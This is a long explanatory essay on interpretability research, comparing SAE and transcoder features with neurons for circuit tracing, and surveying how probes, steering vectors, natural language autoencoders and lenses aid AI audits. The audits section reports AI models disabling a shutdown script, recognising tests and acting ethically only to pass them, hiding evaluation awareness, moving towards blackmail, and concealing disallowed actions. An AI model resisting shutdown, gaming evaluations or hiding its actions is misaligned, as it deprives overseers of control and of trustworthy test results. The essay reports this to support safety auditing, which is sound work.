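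The random-baseline tests and the SAEBench audit cover only SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues say that others could freeze parts of a transcoder in the same way, but they did not try it and don't claim that the gaps would be the same size. Researchers also judge attribution graphs by different measures, such as the replacement score and interventions in the original model. The SAEBench audit did not examine these measures, which have their own weaknesses.

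Transcoders also make it easier to check a label, because researchers can look up a feature's virtual weights. In an example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, an SAE feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input. This leaves open whether English surnames would activate it too. With transcoders, researchers can compare how strongly the Polish and English surname features connect to the later feature, although a large weight may still be interference.

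## Could neurons be traced instead of learned features?

Reconstruction errors, feature splitting and false mechanisms all come from training a second network to stand in for the model. Neurons are already part of the model, so tracing them doesn't require a second network. A trace made of neurons needs no error nodes, because the outputs of a layer's neurons add up exactly to the output of its MLP. Researchers can also follow neurons through a model's training, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out, while learned features need extra computation for each new version of the model. It is still unclear whether people can understand the resulting trace.

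### Early evidence against neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a comparison from the same year, in which a person scored neurons and SAE features without knowing which were which. The features scored much higher. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

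The most relevant comparison for tracing came in 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs from both transcoders and the neurons of their 18-layer model. They had noticed that neurons are easier to interpret when strongly active, so they set neuron activations below a threshold to zero. For the graphs, they chose the threshold at which neurons scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as the features of their smallest transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder still clearly beat the neurons on interpretability and graph quality.

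The threshold may explain part of this result, because a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the threshold is 1. Neuron A has an activation of 0.8 and adds 4 to the correct logit per unit of activation, so it contributes 3.2. Neuron B has an activation of 2 but adds only 0.1 per unit, so it contributes 0.2. The threshold removes A and keeps B. Removing neurons also creates a reconstruction error that the full set doesn't have.

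A fairer test would replace the features with neurons and change nothing else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report this test. They did write that researchers could use neurons with the rest of their method and still gain useful insights.

### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. This model, like many recent ones, has gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream:

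$$n_u = \text{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_u \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{up}}_u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones, so the gate largely determines whether the neuron is active. The other reading can have either sign, so an active neuron can add its output vector to the stream or subtract it.

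The researchers made two changes to earlier methods. One was to treat the activations $n_u$ as the neurons. Previous comparisons had often used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also estimated each neuron's effect with RelP, a method that freezes the same parts of the model as an attribution graph does, along with the factor $\sigma(z)$ in SiLU. RelP also halves the slopes of the product of the two readings, because the full slopes would count the product twice. If the readings are 2 and 3, the product is 6, and the slope with respect to each reading is the value of the other. Multiplying each reading by its slope gives 6 twice, or 12 in total. With halved slopes, each reading gets credit for 3, and the total is 6.

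The researchers tested subject-verb agreement on the four kinds of sentence that Marks and colleagues had used. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the remaining neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed the behaviour almost completely. Circuits of SAE features for the MLP outputs were about as small, even though they could include error nodes.

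A small circuit can still be hard to read. When the researchers traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons, about as many as there are nodes in a pruned attribution graph. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states.

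Across 50 questions of the same kind, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that single neurons can carry out a recognisable step. But someone still had to choose 23 neurons out of 257, and the researchers excluded 12 from their circuits by hand.

The connections are harder to reduce. For verb agreement, the researchers started with the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80% of the behaviour.

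### A new reading of the classic examples

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. The idea came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image model InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

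InceptionV1's last layer was another reason for believing in superposition, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames the network's architecture. When the architecture was later improved, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Superposition also predicts that a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts instead. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars. This is the most direct evidence in the essay against superposition in neurons, but it comes from image models.

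Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From these audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023. That study measured whether a short explanation could predict most of the variation in a neuron's activation, while Cammarata asks whether the neuron's activations have one main purpose. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimates also depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single purpose. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic*, but its weak activations include text about other voyages and steam engines.

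Cammarata attributes many of the remaining odd mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who finds this neuron in a trace still has to check which of the three it was responding to.

### The neuron that writes "John"

Older studies usually judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, instead ask what the neuron adds to the residual stream on a given input. A neuron has one output vector $w$, so it can only add or subtract a multiple of $w$.

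One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" on both prompts, although a list of these texts would make the neuron look polysemantic.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the neuron's activation is strongly negative on both prompts, so it subtracts $w$. Suppose also that each unit of $w$ lowers the logit for "John" by 0.5.

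| Prompt | Gate reading | Other reading | Activation | Change in "John" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password tool | 3 | −2 | −5.7 | +2.9 |
| Gospel author | 2 | −3 | −5.3 | +2.6 |
| Unrelated text | −3 | −2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The neuron's automatic description is based on when it activates and doesn't mention "John", so a trace that used this description would miss the neuron's effect on the answer. A better label would be "adds John", and the edges into the neuron would show whether passwords or the Gospel had activated it on that prompt. A neuron that looks incoherent across many texts can therefore make sense in a trace of one prompt.

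This approach also tests superposition more directly. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses those neurons for other concepts, a neuron that is active for one concept should often write part of another as well. Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence against frequent, recognisable mixtures, but the figure alone doesn't show how many neurons write anything recognisable.

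A late neuron such as the one for "John" is an easy case because its output is close to the final prediction. Earlier neurons affect the prediction through later parts of the model, where the same vector might have a different meaning. To test this, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

They also examined facts that seem to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. People can therefore still interpret how a model represents a distributed fact, though the explanation needs many nodes.

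In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks without training anything new. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This supports the idea that the vectors have usable meanings, but a neuron can be useful for steering without being a complete unit of the model's computation.

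### How many neurons matter?

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP in this model consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

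They then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in, based on what had activated the neuron and how later parts of the model used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though the researchers accept that some are truly polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
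- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had done, measured against the most that could be recovered.
- Models used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Recovering the damage is the most informative test for tracing because it measures whether the description captures activations that matter to the model. Telling activating text from random text is a much easier test. SAE features that stayed close to random directions also did well on a similar labelling test, so a high score on this kind of test doesn't show that neurons are the right units. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines, which is the right kind of comparison here.

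All of the sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the test did not touch the model's shared expert, which processes every token. If the shared expert's neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same increase in loss.

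inneratom-ai also measured 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and allowed each the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But they have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose in every family of dense models, which are models without separate experts.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
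|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A cross-layer transcoder has only tens or hundreds of active features per token, but the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on just half of the test tokens. A fair comparison would count neurons and features at the same loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of predictions points in favour of neurons.

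The numbers in the table also overstate the difficulty of tracing one answer. They count the neurons that a model needs to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, while a trace includes only those that affect a particular output. In the Dallas example, the trace included 257 neurons over the whole prompt.

The router may also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look cleaner than they are. It sends similar tokens to the same expert, so each neuron receives a limited range of inputs. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same check has not yet been done on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

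### Superposition in the residual stream

Neurons could be readable even if the superposition hypothesis is partly right. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The stream needs compression much more because it has to carry information between all the layers. If the neurons were compressed as well, the overlaps would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

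This view fits the evidence from neurons reasonably well, but interference is still a problem. A model has many more neurons in total than the stream has dimensions, so the output of one neuron can overlap by accident with the input of another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that even a perfect set of features would have accidental connections. Its argument applies to neurons too, so a map of all connections between them would need the same kind of filtering.

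A fixed output vector may not have a fixed meaning either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. One label for a direction can therefore be wrong at some strengths, which is a problem for both neurons and features. However, these vectors were trained to behave this way, so they don't show that the behaviour is common in neurons or features.

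*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions which models and inputs the new results cover. Outsiders can't check whether the methods work on major laboratories' unpublished architectures. Interpretability should also help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a neuron's main role in ordinary text may not be the role that matters.

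### Training a model with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections, leaving fewer for the model's other computations.

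To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units that could perform the task with all other units set to their average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron in an early MLP detects quotation marks, and another activates positively for double quotes and negatively for single quotes. An attention head later uses the detector's output to find the opening mark and copies the information about its type. The circuit is small enough to describe completely, including why the head attends where it does.

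The main drawback is that a sparse model needs far more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same ability. The circuits also explain only the sparse model, not the ordinary models people use. The researchers tried to connect the two by training maps between the layers of a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, but this work is preliminary.

### What would decide between neurons and features?

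Defenders of neurons still have to explain some older evidence from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. The neuron that best tracks Arabic script responds to a mix of languages, so it could be one of Cammarata's broad concepts in a network with few neurons. A common purpose is harder to see in the neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so showing that superposition is absent would not prove that each neuron has a single meaning.

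A few hundred neurons can do as well as SAE features on verb agreement, which defenders of features have to explain. They also have to explain why the features that don't resemble single neurons added so little in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of Jacobians. If concepts were usually spread over many neurons, those features should have contributed much more.

A direct test would trace the same prompts in one model with neurons, transcoder features and random directions, using the same number of nodes for each. People or models would label the nodes without knowing which kind they were, with equal access to activating texts, outputs and connections. They would then predict what happens in the original model when someone changes a group of nodes on new prompts. Features would justify the compute needed to train them and the errors they introduce only if they led to better predictions than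 neurons did.

The test should include rare concepts, since learned features would help most if a model has too few neurons to give each of these concepts its own. It should also vary model size, because the number of neurons that matter rises as models grow, even though their share falls. inneratom-ai has announced a study that would check whether independent labelling supports Cammarata's 90% estimate, but not whether neurons give better traces than features.

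## Has feature tracing proved useful for checking AI systems?

People who check a model before its release want to know whether a tool finds problems they would otherwise miss. They can use features in three ways, each of which has alternatives that take fewer resources.

| Use of features | What it can reveal | Cheaper ways to look |
|---|---|---|
| Reading which ones are active | what the model represents as it works | read its written reasoning, or train a linear probe |
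| Steering with them | whether a representation affects behaviour | add a vector averaged from contrasting texts, or reword the prompt |
| Tracing a circuit | how one representation led to another and to the output | change parts of the prompt and compare outputs |

Most of the practical evidence is about reading and steering.

### Detecting harmful requests

Suppose a company wants to flag requests with harmful intent. The simple approach is to collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, which computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation vector $x$ and flags the request if the score is positive. A sparse SAE probe instead uses a small set $K$ of features:

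$$\sum_{i \in K} v_i f_i + b .$$

People can read the labels of the features in $K$, which should help them notice when a probe has learned a bad rule. If all the harmful examples in the training data happen to be rude, a linear probe may learn to detect rudeness instead of harm. In a sparse probe, a "rude language" feature would stand out, and a researcher could remove it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected sparse SAE probes to cope better with text unlike their training examples. But in the team's 2025 tests on harmful intent, they did worse than simple linear probes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the prediction seems to have been largely false. SAEs did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

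One possible reason is that the SAE probe receives less information. The activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, so the linear probe's score includes a term $w \cdot \varepsilon$ that no combination of features can supply. Say a harmful request adds 1 to the score through the reconstruction and 2 through the error, and the bias is $b = -2$. The linear probe scores the request at 1 and flags it, while a probe that uses only the reconstruction scores it at $-1$ and misses it. A probe limited to a small set of features also can't combine many weak signals.

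In a fair comparison, SAEs did worse than other methods at detecting something researchers can already name. The tests didn't measure how well features reveal a problem nobody was looking for, and they didn't involve circuits.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers using this approach choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

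Near-complete understanding of a model still seemed far out of reach to the researchers, but very incomplete understanding had already produced useful results. AI progress had also turned some hypothetical safety concerns into real behaviour that they could study. They regretted spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, because they could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant for anyone trying to use the SAE. They learned far more from practical tasks, and gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

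They still consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. Their examples include finding that a model represents whether a name is familiar, extracting a hidden goal and detecting planning. They think building a dataset works better once there is a clear target.

One of the team's own investigations needed no access to activations. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that a shutdown would come before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, rather than trying to preserve itself. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. This method works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning.

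### What features have added to audits

An audit is a search for dangerous or unwanted tendencies in a model, usually before release. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

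The tests alone gave a misleading answer, so access to the model's activations clearly helped. But learned features were not essential, since Nanda and colleagues report that SAEs did not beat the simple steering vector. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for trying simple methods. The 8% figure is uncertain because the vector only partly removed the problem and may have changed the model in other ways.

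Anthropic nevertheless uses SAE features routinely. According to its *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, researchers typically start from transcripts with concerning behaviour and look for important active features. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts, or build attribution graphs to explain the behaviour. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features.

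In this routine, someone has usually found the bad behaviour already by reading transcripts, so the features help to explain it. Researchers would also get a steering vector from the same contrasting prompts with very little work. Features add a list of separate labels, one of which may describe a difference the researchers hadn't thought of, but much of that advantage is lost if the labels are poor.

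Two cases described earlier come closer to a practical use of tracing. One is Claude 3.5 Haiku's lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions when users state a harmful purpose. Ordinary testing was enough to reveal the drop, and a probe might have shown that the model still represented the right answer. A steering vector might even have restored the accuracy, but it wouldn't have shown which attention heads were involved, whereas Anthropic's trace did.

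The other case is the "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers could have found the one that leads to blackmail by steering with each candidate in turn, so knowing how the features connect mainly reduced the number of trials. That reduction could be large when there are thousands of candidates.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main agenda used to be understanding models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the year before the update, the team moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root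 causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason to trace features is that people may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the written reasoning explained Gemini's behaviour, but this method would fail if the decisive step never appeared in the text.

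AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey argues that investigating such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led it to act.

Circuit tracing belongs to the older agenda, but the move away from that agenda reflects a change in priorities, not a finding that traced circuits are wrong. Tracing is also meant to help find the root cause of an action. Anthropic has kept publishing on circuits, and in August 2026 *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* started from the hope of reading a network like a computer program. The two laboratories give somewhat different reasons for the change. Google DeepMind's researchers stress disappointing results from SAEs, while Lindsey stresses the urgency of other work.

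### Describing activations in English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do much the same job as reading features, but they produce a written description instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two language models, both copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $x$ and writes a description $d$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

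$$d = V(x), \qquad \hat{x} = R(d), \qquad \text{reward} = -\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 .$$

The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that $x$ came from. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, the reconstructor's activation after reading a description differs from the activation produced by the original text, so a learned linear map and offset convert one into the other. Both models first learn from pairs of activations and text summaries written by Claude, because training is otherwise unstable. Reinforcement learning then favours descriptions that improve reconstruction. In a version for Qwen3-8B, the verbalizer writes eight descriptions of each activation, and training compares their rewards.

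In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A probe for evaluation awareness might also have revealed them, but someone would have had to think of the concept and build a dataset first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

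*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares natural language autoencoders (NLAs) with simply asking the model. One task is to identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay has. The paper gave Qwen3-8B either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from that text, and asked for each writer's attributes in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it had the descriptions. The activations therefore contain information that the model doesn't readily state, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

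NLAs can also describe what fine-tuning has changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models.

However, the descriptions can be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. A false detail isn't penalized if the reconstructor ignores it. For instance, "a nurse" and "a nurse from Lyon" would earn the same reward if the city didn't affect the reconstructed activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to limit such errors by first turning the activation back into the source text. A separate model then answers questions using only that text, so people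 can see what each answer was based on.

An SAE makes some errors easier to check than a written description does, because its reconstruction of an activation is a weighted sum of features. Researchers can remove one feature and calculate exactly what the reconstruction loses. An investigator may prefer to read a sentence such as "the model suspects a test", but will need another method to find which part of the activation produced the word "suspects".

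### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler tool that lists words a model represents at an intermediate layer. For the Dallas question, we hope to see "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". The lens uses Jacobians, matrices that describe how later activity responds to small changes at that layer. Researchers average them over many token positions and use the result to translate an activation into words.

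A plain average gives every position equal weight, even though some gradients are very noisy. Suppose a direction raises the score of "Texas" by 0.5 at one position and by 0.7 at another, but a noisy third position gives $-6$. The average is $-1.6$, so the direction appears to suppress the word. Without the third position, the average is 0.6.

The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a Jacobian $\bar{J}_k$ for each one. It then combines them with learned weights,

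$$J^{++} = \sum_k \alpha_k \bar{J}_k ,$$

which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor results. It also uses a better way of computing the gradients and filters out irrelevant words. The final lens is still one matrix per layer, so it is cheap to apply.

In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens was better than two earlier lenses at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. We can't tell from that comparison whether it beats SAE features. A lens should work best for concepts with a short name. It would probably have trouble with a feature like "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which matters for addition but isn't a word the model is about to use.

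### One set of features for a whole turn

Ordinary SAEs produce too many feature activations to read. With an L0 of 100, meaning 100 active features per token, a 500-token answer has 50,000 activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Turn-averaged SAEs average the residual stream over one user or assistant turn, then find features in the resulting vector. With the same L0, the whole answer would have 100 active features.

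Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* directly compares turn-averaged SAEs with per-token SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much more useful to someone looking for mistakes.

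Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. It chose the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it used features to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token ones. This task is easier with per-token features because they often contain specific words from the text.

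However, averaging could hide a brief but important event. If a feature has an activation of 50 at one token and is inactive at the other 499, its average is 0.1. Averaging also removes the token positions that a circuit trace needs. An auditor could use the averages to find a suspicious turn, then examine the per-token features in that turn.

### Reasons to keep tracing

The coarser tools can show that a representation is present without showing where it came from or what effect it had. Suppose an NLA finds that a model suspected it was being tested just before it refused a harmful request. The model might have refused anyway, which researchers could check by steering against the suspicion. A trace could also show which words in the prompt caused the suspicion, which would help them write a more realistic test. But a trace usually explains one output token, and a model working as an agent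 may write thousands before it does anything harmful. Investigators would need another tool to find which token to trace.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging this research mainly by its results on practical tasks. Interpretability methods have drawbacks that black-box methods avoid, so comparing them on the same tasks may favour work that raises scores over work that produces understanding. This concern is reasonable, since discovering how Haiku tracks line length, for example, would not improve a score on a benchmark for detecting harmful requests. But tasks can also measure understanding. Nanda and colleagues suggest using an explanation to make a falsifiable prediction and then testing it, much as researchers did when they replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones.

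A commenter on their announcement objected more broadly that major scientific advances often come from curiosity and rarely from a plan for having an impact. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and think some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they expect too many to do so because many find it the most appealing kind of work. They recommend setting a time limit on open-ended exploration and then checking whether the results help with a real task.

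Training a CLT for a large model is expensive, but Nanda and colleagues say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has a CLT and can make graphs easily. Tracing neurons instead would avoid the expense of training one. Cammarata hopes that AI agents will run the experiments needed to test explanations on a large scale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.
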